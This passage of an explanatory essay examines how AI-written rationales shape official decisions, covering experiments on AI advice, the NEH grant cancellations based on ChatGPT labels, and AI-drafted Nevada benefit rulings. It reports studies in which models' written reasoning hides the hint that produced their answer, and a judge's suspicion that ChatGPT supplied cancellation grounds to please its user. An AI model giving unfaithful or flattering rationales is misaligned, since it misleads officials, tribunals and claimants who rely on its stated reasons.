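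The larger set of sessions fits these accounts. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of including that topic, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Part of this link could exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written. But writers were randomly assigned a favourable or a critical assistant, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, so the assistant did affect what people wrote about. Its bias was deliberately strong, so ordinary writing tools may have less effect.

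People may put their names to a text even when they know that it misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 2,939 people to write about politics with and without AI, and 11,091 others to judge the writers from their paragraphs. Readers judged the AI-assisted writers to be more opinionated and more competent. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the assisted text after learning about them. A caseworker might similarly keep a draft that sounds more certain than she is because it is better written than her own.

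*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember which ideas and wording they produced with AI and which without it. If a claimant appeals months after the refusal, the caseworker may therefore be unable to tell a tribunal whether the stated ground came from her or from the system.

### Losing what only the person knew

When an AI explains its advice, people can also give less weight to reasons they already have. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this in a simulated hiring task with 752 people. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted whether each of 40 new candidates should be hired. They saw ratings of every candidate's education and experience and, for the last 20, also a rating of personality fit, which represented what a manager might learn by meeting the candidate.

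The AI never had the personality rating, and participants knew this. That rating mattered most, because the formula for the right answers gave it a weight of 1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. Participants first decided on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They received a small payment for each correct answer at both stages. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

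Without the personality rating, participants' final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7 per cent of the time when they saw no reasoning and 90.7 per cent when they saw the long version of its reasoning. That did no harm, because the AI was better than people who had only the same information. Once participants had the personality rating, they had good grounds to overrule the AI more often, and they did, but those who had seen its reasoning overruled it less. They agreed with it 81.7 per cent of the time after the long version and 81.3 per cent after the short one, compared with 77.3 per cent with no reasoning.

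Seeing the AI's reasoning reduced how much participants gained from information the AI lacked. The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, by 16.2 points among those who saw the short version and by 15.0 points among those who saw the long one. Participants still used most of what they knew, so "crowds out" is a strong term for a loss of about three points out of 18. But the loss occurred even though they had already committed to a decision, had money at stake and knew exactly what the AI was missing. An official may not be told what the AI is missing. For example, a caseworker who has learned from a claimant that a friend was repaying a loan may see nothing on her screen to indicate that the system lacked this information.

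The reasoning participants saw was also one-sided. Chen and colleagues edited the long version to give three lines of thought that all led to the recommendation, and the short version to give just one of them. A rationale that included the best argument for the other decision might have had a different effect.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that accepting or declining AI advice increased participants' confidence in themselves. One possible explanation given in the paper is that people who declined the advice became more confident to justify declining it. If so, an official who overrules the system may still be rationalizing when she explains her decision.

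### Explanations that people can check

Other experiments have found that explanations sometimes help people catch an AI's mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI's answer is only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is easier than solving the maze.

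Most explanations in this research showed which words or figures had counted most in the AI's prediction. This can help a person understand how the system works without helping her judge whether it is right. Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five results where the explanation let people check the AI's answer. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such improvement, and in the remaining three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results had been published.

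One of those five results comes from a more direct test by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five maze studies with 731 people, they varied how hard the maze was, how easy the explanation was to follow and how much a correct answer paid. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers in hard mazes, where checking the explanation saved a lot of work, but made no difference in easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was simpler or the reward was higher. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this view, a caseworker with a long queue may approve recommendations without reading them because checking takes time her office hasn't given her.

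The later hiring experiment also fits the argument. The AI's reasoning could explain why a candidate's education and experience supported a particular decision, but participants could not use it to verify that decision, which also depended on a rating the AI did not have.

A benefits caseworker can check a rationale that reads "the claimant declared £900 a month, but page 4 of her bank statements shows £1,400" by turning to page 4. A rationale that reads "the claimant's circumstances indicate elevated risk" gives her nothing so specific to check. If she reads page 4 and refuses the claim because of what she finds there, the system has helped her find a reason of her own. Fok and Weld point out that a drawn path can prove that a maze has a way through, but a bad path does not prove that it has none. Similarly, page 4 can establish that the figures differ, but not that nothing elsewhere in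 the file explains the difference.

### Whether the rationale gives the model's reason

Some researchers want decision-makers to use the AI's explanation when they justify their decisions to others. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, argue that if an AI influenced a decision, how it reached its result may be part of the justification. The explanation can serve this purpose only if it is accurate.

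Researchers can test this by planting a hint. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. If it does not, the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning it leaves out or misstates what produced the answer. The test resembles the experiments with swapped photographs, because the researchers know something about the cause of the answer and can compare the explanation with it.

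Turpin and co-authors ran an early version of this experiment in 2023. In some trials they gave the model worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), and in others the user suggested an answer. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks. The written reasoning almost never mentioned the hint and instead gave other grounds for the wrong answer.

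Those models wrote out their steps only because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a thorough rationale is not necessarily accurate. Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ. An office could run the same test on its own system by adding and removing details in sample files.

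Suppose that a former caseworker left a note in the claimant's file saying "possible fraud?", with no evidence. The system recommends refusal because of the note and would recommend payment without it, but the rationale it gives is that the declared income is inconsistent. The new caseworker approves the refusal because she thinks the system is usually right, and she copies its rationale into her letter. The letter leaves out both her motivating reason and the note that caused the system's recommendation, so it fails the causal standard whether we read it as her explanation or as the system's.

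If the claimant appeals and proves that her income was consistent, the caseworker runs the file through the system again. The note is still there, so the system recommends refusal again but gives a different reason. She could go on disproving reasons indefinitely without addressing the note that is causing the refusals.

Faithfulness matters much less if the caseworker checks the sentence herself. Fok and Weld say that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to how well people decide, since a path through a maze is correct or incorrect however the computer found it. If the incomes do differ, and she refuses the claim for that reason but would pay it if the claimant explained the difference, the letter gives her genuine reason even though it misdescribes the system's. The note may still have done harm, because it determined which files the system flagged and what she was told to look for.

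### Making room for the person's own reasons

One remedy is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's. A reviewer can then compare that view with the final decision to see whether the recommendation changed it, which the caseworker may be unable to report accurately. Deciding first was not enough in the hiring experiment, where all participants did so and the AI's reasoning still led them to use their private knowledge less. However, they recorded only their decisions, and writing down their reasons as well might make people less likely to forget them.

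Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, asked 21 people to manage an imaginary investment portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old, using two kinds of assistant. One recommended funds to buy. The other asked participants to write down what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with its comments added in bold. Participants made slightly better decisions with the second assistant and found that it fitted their own thinking better. The first took less effort and gave them more new ideas, and they were evenly split over which they preferred.

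The study is too small to settle which design leads to better decisions, and it did not test whether people based their decisions on the written rationales. But the second design puts the person's comments in bold, so readers can see which reasons the person had before the AI contributed. That would be useful to a tribunal whatever the study's results, because people are poor at remembering which ideas were theirs and which came from AI.

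Making people think first also has drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that used "cognitive forcing functions", such as a delay before the AI's explanation appeared. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but they also accepted fewer right ones, and they performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. A busy office might soon drop such a system, or its staff might enter a token first decision to get to the recommendation. The hiring experiment discouraged token decisions by paying for the first decision as well as the last.

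Another remedy is to leave out the recommendation. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues for "pre-conclusive" tools, which help with the reasoning but leave the conclusion to the person. He draws on Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI", in which the person suggests an answer and the system supplies evidence for and against it. A caseworker who suspected undeclared income could ask for everything in the file that bears on it, including the loan, but she would have to reach her own conclusion because the system would not offer one.

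Koon did not test the idea, but Reicherts and colleagues describe a comparison by Zhang and co-authors that comes close to doing so. Pilots used either a system that recommended an airport or one that highlighted relevant constraints, such as conditions at nearby airports, while they decided for themselves. They accepted the second system more readily and over-relied on it less often. Pilots decided fastest with the two combined, so an employer might want to add the recommendation back.

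A tool can steer people without recommending anything. The Amazon summaries changed people's ratings, though they did not tell anyone what to buy. If a system finds the bank statement but misses the letter about the loan, the caseworker may reason carefully from what she has and sincerely cite the income gap as her reason for refusing. That would be her genuine reason, but the claimant would still need a way to show her the letter.

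## The humanities grants cancelled on ChatGPT's rationales

In April 2025, the United States government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, museums and other organisations from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. Officials had used ChatGPT to write one-line reasons for listing many of them for cancellation. The letters sent to grantees gave other reasons and carried the name of an acting chairman who had objected to some of the cancellations. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and the officials had to explain their actions under oath. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, decided *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* in the grantees' favour in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Experimenters know where a participant's choice came from because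 they arranged it, and in this case emails, spreadsheets and testimony provide much of the same knowledge.

### From a staff rating to a cancellation letter

In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and "gender ideology" as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021. They rated each grant's connection to these subjects and to environmental justice as high, medium, low or not applicable.

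On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Neither had previous experience of government, grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The same day, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. He wrote that about $322 million of the grant money was unspent and could "presumably be clawed back".

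Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, later published a list of the exhibits (ACLS 2026), which gives the number of descriptions as 1,162. The list's version of the prompt also includes an instruction to avoid phrases such as "this description", which affects only the wording of the answers. Fox did not define DEI and did not know what ChatGPT took it to mean. He and Cavanaugh read none of the grant applications.

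Fox copied the answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff's list. According to ACLS, he replaced the staff's graded ratings with a yes for DEI involvement on every grant they had flagged.

McDonald received this list without knowing that ChatGPT had written any of it. In an email on 1 April, he asked Fox to let any project continue if its rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE sent the letters from email addresses outside the NEH's official system. McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature above his name and that DOGE staff presumably had.

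### Plastics and newspapers

One of the grants supported *How the City Became Plastic*, a history of how the plastics industry persuaded or forced American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics, and added "#DEI". The explanation summarises the project fairly, but nothing in it concerns diversity, equity or inclusion, and it looks like a reason for the "Yes" only because it comes after it.

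Another grant would have paid to digitise African-American newspapers from mid-twentieth-century Los Angeles and the Bay Area. ChatGPT's rationale was that the project "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". This connects the project with DEI in a broad sense. But Congress had authorised the NEH to support work on the culture of minority communities, and had told its chairman to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions, so the fact ChatGPT cited counted in favour of the grant. McDonald testified that he did not think the project involved DEI. ChatGPT also found "inclusivity" in a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, and McDonald said that this rationale "mischaracterizes the grant".

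McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted grounds for cancellation, and had supplied them to satisfy him. Nobody tested this, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No", for example about a programme of war-themed reading for veterans and others in West Texas. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. Most humanities projects relate "at all" to culture, history or identity, and without a definition ChatGPT had little basis for ruling any out. Fox had also asked for the verdict before the explanation. Because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, ChatGPT wrote "Yes" before it wrote the sentence about plastics that was supposed to support it.

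### Whose reasons, and were they genuine?

Fox and Cavanaugh described their aims in emails at the time and later under oath. Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to put "on the road to termination". Cavanaugh said his team's purpose was to reduce the spending of "useless small agencies", and McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate" after the Biden years. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, recalled that they made clear they were looking for any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI.

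The experiments on choice are a reason to be cautious about motives that people report ten months later. But Cavanaugh's spreadsheet of grants to claw back, titled "Biden Grants", dates from the day of the first meeting, so these aims very probably led to the cancellations and meet the causal standard. They also seem to meet the endorsement standard. Fox and Cavanaugh understood and accepted them, and DOGE spared about 40 grants that seemed not to conflict with the new priorities, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. The aims were genuine reasons but bad ones, because they fail the justification standard. McMahon held that neither a supposed viewpoint nor a link with the previous president was a lawful ground for cancelling a grant.

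ChatGPT's rationales are harder to classify. The two examples fail the justification standard, since one cited a fact that had nothing to do with DEI and the other cited a reason to fund the project. The causal standard has to be applied separately to the "Yes" and to the sentence after it. The "Yes" put a grant on the DEI list, and McMahon found that 1,057 grants lost their funding because officials had labelled them as DEI. The sentence after it seems to have influenced nobody. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could point to a case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant. This was rubber-stamping without deference, because someone who does not know what "DEI" means in ChatGPT's answers has little reason to think them reliable.

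Even the "Yes" may have mattered less than it appears to in the spreadsheet. Of the roughly 1,477 grants DOGE listed for cancellation, about 420 had no DEI label, around ten times as many as it spared, so a "No" would probably not have saved the plastics history. McMahon wrote that DEI was the only basis for cancelling the labelled grants, but she also found that officials had targeted grants because they dated from the Biden years, and these figures fit the second finding better. If Fox and Cavanaugh had already decided to cancel nearly everything from those years, the rationales were post hoc rationalizations, even though Fox had each one before the letter went out.

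Fox did defend some of the rationales under oath. ChatGPT had classed a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans after the Civil War, as DEI because it explored an event that affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, saying, "It's focused on a singular race." He understood and accepted this reason, so whether he meets the endorsement standard depends on whether disproving it would have saved the grant. McDonald's email was a rough test of that. He told Fox that some projects on the list had no DEI component, and the cancellations went ahead anyway. Fox and Cavanaugh may have disagreed with him about those projects. But they also cancelled hundreds of grants that nobody had labelled as DEI, so it is doubtful that learning they were wrong about DEI would have changed their minds.

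The letters did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE staff told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that they materially failed to comply with the grant agreement, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. They also cited an executive order on eliminating activities that no statute requires, rather than the orders on DEI and gender that had prompted the review.

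The charge of non-compliance fails all three standards. Nobody had checked whether grantees had broken their terms, so the charge cannot have led to the decision, nobody could have stood by it, and no evidence supported it. In two decades at the NEH, Wolfson could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, all cancelled because the grantee had failed to comply. The reference to the President's agenda is closer to what Fox and Cavanaugh had in mind, so it partly meets the causal standard, but it was too general to explain why they cancelled one project and spared another. It fails the justification standard because an administration's agenda cannot override the purposes that Congress set for the agency.

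The letter gave grantees almost nothing to contest. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, said that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job. It cancelled her $60,000 grant four weeks before the leave began. Proving that she had met every term of the grant would not have helped, and she could not respond to a rationale in a spreadsheet she had never seen.

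McDonald had judged some of the grants on their merits and reached the opposite conclusion from the letters that bore his name. He gave way to Fox and Cavanaugh without knowing that ChatGPT was involved, so he was neither deferring to it nor approving its answers without thinking. He later testified that he "was the final decider", but McMahon did not believe him. He could not say why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones, so he could not have explained the decisions to anyone who wrote to him at the address in the letter.

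### What American law requires of an agency's reasons

Four Supreme Court decisions set out how American courts treat an agency's reasons. *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) concerned an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission that stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they had bought while the company was being reorganised. The Commission had relied on old court rulings about the duties of people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order by appealing to its expertise in reorganisations. The Court refused to consider this defence because courts must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Commission later reached the same result on grounds drawn from its own experience, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947. The rule against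 post hoc rationalization therefore allows an agency to keep its conclusion if the agency itself decides again for the better reason.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found connect to its choice. The government had dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It argued that the belts manufacturers planned to fit were too easy to detach, but it never considered requiring airbags instead.

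A well-written explanation could satisfy both rules even if it had nothing to do with why the agency acted. The Court addressed this in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the census case. The Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court accepted that the facts could have supported adding the question, but it rejected the decision because the stated reason was contrived. In effect, the decision met the justification standard but failed the causal standard. The Court also said, however, that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because an official might have had others.

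Evidence that a reason is contrived is hard to get, largely because of *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The Secretary of Agriculture had set the fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, and a lower court let lawyers question him about how he had studied the evidence and how much he had relied on his staff. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned, because courts should not probe an official's mind any more than a judge's. In 1936, in the same dispute, it had ruled that whoever decides must personally consider the evidence, and other countries have similar rules. After the 1941 ruling, outsiders could seldom check whether an official had done so.

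AI-supplied rationales could satisfy these rules. *Chenery* excludes justifications that lawyers devise once a case reaches court, but a language model can write one in seconds before the official signs, and it is then on file as the agency's explanation at the time. If it is well written, it may satisfy *State Farm* too. The only remaining obstacle would be *Department of Commerce*, which depends on someone finding evidence of how the decision was really made.

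### How the files came out

In the NEH case, that evidence came out because the official file contained so little. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally works from the administrative record, the material that the decision-makers considered. The government first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, recounts that the government resisted providing anything beyond the administrative record and allegedly refused to search DOGE's records at all.

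McMahon's judgment describes the ruling of 18 December 2025, which required the government to complete the record with everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly, and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence from everyone involved. The 27 documents contained no explanation from the time of how officials had selected the grants, who had applied any criteria or what information they had looked at. A court cannot apply the rule against post hoc rationalization without the reasoning the agency relied on when it acted. After the ruling, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson testified in January 2026.

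A prompt is useful evidence partly because it avoids the difficulty in *Morgan*. Nobody has to probe an official's mind to read the question he typed or to see that he pasted in the answer unchanged. A caseworker who skims a colleague's memo and signs it leaves much less evidence. But records can be lost, as when McDonald set his Signal messages to delete themselves after a few days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. McMahon imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that officials meant to deprive them of evidence. National associations had also litigated for seven months to get the December ruling, and few people refused a benefit could afford to do that.

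### What the judge decided

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three claims:

- The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials cancelled grants for the views they saw in them and for their association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the guarantee of equal protection in the Fifth Amendment, because officials used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.
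- DOGE had no authority from Congress to cancel NEH grants.

The free-speech ruling depends on what motivated the officials, and it comes close to applying the causal standard. Officials cancelled projects for their supposed connection to DEI, and it made no difference whether that connection was real. ChatGPT's mistakes, such as labelling the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI, were therefore no defence. For equal protection, the question was mainly what criteria officials had used. ChatGPT had answered "Yes" about a discussion series on Chinese American veterans because the series would recognise their contributions, and "No" about the veterans in West Texas. The ruling on authority depended on who had decided, and McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf". That ruling would have been the same if every rationale had been excellent.

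McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", the claim that *Chenery*, *State Farm* and *Department of Commerce* bear on most directly. The plaintiffs had argued this claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. When she temporarily blocked the cancellations in July 2025, she found that the plaintiffs were likely to win under that Act to the extent that their claim rested on the free-speech violation. But in two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that some claims under the Act over cancelled grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over government contracts. Since the plaintiffs were entitled to the same relief anyway, McMahon left the question until the Supreme Court settles it. The Authors Guild, which brought one of the two lawsuits, also lists only the three successful claims in its statement.

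The government would probably have lost on this claim too. In court, its lawyers defended the cancellations as a way to prioritise merit, end preferential treatment and reduce waste. The letters did not give merit or preferential treatment as grounds, so *Chenery* would have excluded both. McMahon also found no evidence that anyone had compared the grants on merit. *State Farm* requires an agency to connect the facts to its decision, but the standard letter did not connect any fact about a project to its cancellation. The charge of non-compliance looks contrived in the sense used in *Department of Commerce*. The rule against post hoc rationalization led to the disclosure of the files, but the court decided the case on other legal grounds.

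According to McMahon, the government mainly argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, that a new administration may set its own priorities and need not fund every kind of speech, and that McDonald had made the final decision. She replied that the plaintiffs were relying on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's powers, not on their contracts. She accepted that an administration could set priorities for future grants within the law, but Congress had asked for the subjects that DOGE treated as disqualifying. She also found that McDonald had not made the final decision, as McDonald's own email showed.

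The government also suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. She pointed out that lawyers punished by courts for citing AI-invented cases could have offered the same excuse.

Her reply settles who is answerable for the rationales, but it does not show that anyone at DOGE had them as reasons. She limited the point by writing that the classifications were the government's own "for constitutional purposes". An institution can be responsible for a sentence that nobody in it has thought about, and grantees need that rule because an office could otherwise escape blame for an unlawful ground by proving that no one had read it. But this responsibility does not make a pasted sentence an official's genuine reason. An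 agency that wanted credit for a good AI-supplied rationale would still have to show that someone had based a decision on it.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and permanently barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the grant money immediately, and the NEH may still act against a grant on lawful grounds specific to that grant. When she ruled, the plaintiffs were already appealing her 2025 dismissal of the part of the case about the closure of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS (2026) announced that the federal appeals court in New York would hear that appeal on 29 May 2026. The Authors Guild plaintiffs have reserved the right to raise the "arbitrary and capricious" claim on appeal, or if the law changes.

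## Benefit and immigration rulings drafted for an official to sign

ChatGPT wrote a line or so about each humanities grant. Some agencies now want AI to write whole rulings for an official to check and sign.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

People refused unemployment benefit in Nevada can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and issues a written decision. The state has hired Google to supply a system that reads the hearing transcript and documents, looks up the relevant law and earlier appeals, and drafts a ruling. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported in September 2024 that a referee who agrees with the draft signs and issues it, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Edelman's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) says the system is expected to cut the time per ruling from three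 hours to five minutes.

Accounts conflict about when the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation began using the system. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described it as already in use, with the AI taking two minutes to produce a decision and the referee another three to five to check it. The department's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported a cut in turnaround time of up to 75 per cent. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department was only about to start using the system, because it had not been accurate enough. In tests on old appeals, it had cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The department's director, Christopher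 Sewell, said both problems had since been fixed. A later opinion column by Bryan Driscoll in the same publication, *Wrong answers, faster*, says the department has now rolled the system out.

The 2026 account is more believable because Sewell himself explained the delay and the 2025 figures may describe trials. Stanfield also linked the system to the backlog's disappearance. But according to Gizmodo, the department had already cut the backlog from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, months before the launch.

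The five minutes also exclude the referee's review, which a spokesperson told The Nevada Independent could add 10 to 30 minutes. A ruling without AI takes from ten minutes to several hours, so the system could save a lot of time on long cases but make simple ones slower.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, probably overstated the problem in telling Gizmodo that the state would save the time it hoped to only if referees gave the drafts a very cursory review. Stanfield said that writing up a case with many witnesses could take a day, and checking a text is usually quicker than writing one. The referee has also conducted the hearing. Suppose she disbelieved an employer's story that a worker walked out, and the draft awards benefit because the employer dismissed him. If she had reached that conclusion for that reason before reading the draft, the system has written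 down her own reason, and the ruling can meet the causal standard even though she wrote none of it. She is better placed to give her own reasons than a caseworker who sees the word "refuse" before opening the file.

Her advantage shrinks as the hearing gets longer. Some hearings last five hours, and a referee with three to five minutes can't look much up in the transcript. She will have to rely on her memory, and she may fill the gaps in it from the draft. If she was still undecided when the hearing ended, she may adopt the draft's conclusion.

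A mistake at this stage can be hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a district court cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with its own. If the system invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, the court may have to let the error stand. The claimant may not know to look for such a mistake, because the state does not need consent to put an appeal through the system.

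The contract requires the system to reach decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. This is a reasonable test on old appeals, because staff can compare the system's ruling with one a referee made without AI. Once referees start from the draft, there is no independent ruling to compare it with. Agreement could then rise because the system has improved or because referees have stopped looking closely, and staff couldn't tell which from the percentage. State senator Skip Daly feared the latter: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

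### The cost of disagreeing

Nevada's procedure makes it easier to agree with a draft than to reject it. A referee who has doubts can sign in a moment, or she can reread the transcript, rewrite the ruling and answer questions about why she departed from the recommendation. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that referees will check a draft when the effort seems worthwhile, as participants did with an AI's answers. Driscoll also points to workplace pressure. A referee knows that if she keeps rejecting drafts, she will slow down a $2.6 million project that her director has championed in public.

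The inquiry is sensible because the department learns from disagreements what the system gets wrong. The department could reduce the pressure to agree by also investigating a random sample of the drafts that referees signed unchanged, since referees who agreed might then have to explain themselves too.

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next for a person on its records. Disclosures obtained by Privacy International, a campaign group, indicate that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with heavy caseloads and targets from accepting recommendations simply because it is less work.

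According to a 2024 decision by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one, and that there are no targets for how many they accept or reject. This answers the worry that managers might demand acceptances, but not the worry about effort, which would remain even if every manager were neutral. Privacy International took the matter to the ICO in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). Computer Weekly reported the group's claim that the tool's design nudges caseworkers towards accepting recommendations.

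The form requires reasons only from staff who reject a recommendation, though this does not prove that anyone has accepted one unread. A caseworker can accept a recommendation to act against a migrant without recording her own reasons, so a lawyer who later looks for them may find nothing. An accepted recommendation needs an explanation at least as much as a rejected one, because it can lead to action against someone.

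### Considering a case in person

Australian courts have sometimes asked whether the official who signed a decision considered the case at all. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, traces the duty to consider a case to *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). A federal minister, Robert Tickner, had to decide whether to protect an area near Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, where developers wanted to build a bridge. Aboriginal women had explained why the area was sacred to them, but did not want their reasons made public. The law required Tickner to consider the representations he received. He relied on a summary of some of the most important ones, and the court held that he had not considered them as the law required.

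Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained. But the minister had to learn the facts and arguments and judge their worth himself, without adopting someone else's assessment. Justice Kiefel held that a minister who reads only a summary of the documents is considering "someone else's view of them". The same objection applies to a language model's summary, however accurate.

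The duty has limits. It came from a statute that required the minister to decide personally, and many officials work under laws that let them delegate. A busy minister also can't read everything. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the material ran to more than 700 pages. Pasquale thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read every page, but holds that the minister must carefully consider the main arguments and any supporting points that could decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, Pasquale suggests appointing more ministers or having Parliament share the power more widely. The court still ruled against the minister in *Carrascalao*, because it concluded that he could not have properly considered two men's cases in the 43 minutes, at most, that he spent on them before cancelling their visas.

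*Carrascalao* is useful here because the court compared the time the minister had with the work he had to do, and did not need him to admit anything. A log of when an official opened a draft and when she signed it would support the same kind of inference, though it would have to cover everything she did on the case. Five minutes would be strong evidence against an official who had seen nothing else, but much weaker evidence against a Nevada referee who had just spent three hours listening to the witnesses.

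An official can consider a case and still decide it for reasons other than the ones he gives. A minister could read all 700 pages, cancel the visa because a newspaper had criticised him, and sign a draft that gives the risk of reoffending as the reason. He would have met the duty in *Tickner*, but his stated reason would fail the causal standard.

A related rule forbids officials to fetter their discretion. When the law gives an official a choice, she may follow a general policy, but she must be willing to depart from it when the facts of a case warrant it. She may not let the policy, or a tool, decide for her. Pasquale draws on Yee-Fui Ng's book *Combatting the Code*, which suggests that people in Britain and Australia could use this rule to challenge officials who rely too heavily on technology. American law has no equivalent and focuses on the explanation an agency gives.

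Fettering is hard to prove from results alone. An official who accepts 98 per cent of a system's recommendations may have stopped thinking, or the system may be right that often. A better test, close to the endorsement standard, is whether she would accept a recommendation after learning information the system lacked.

### Signing someone else's reasons

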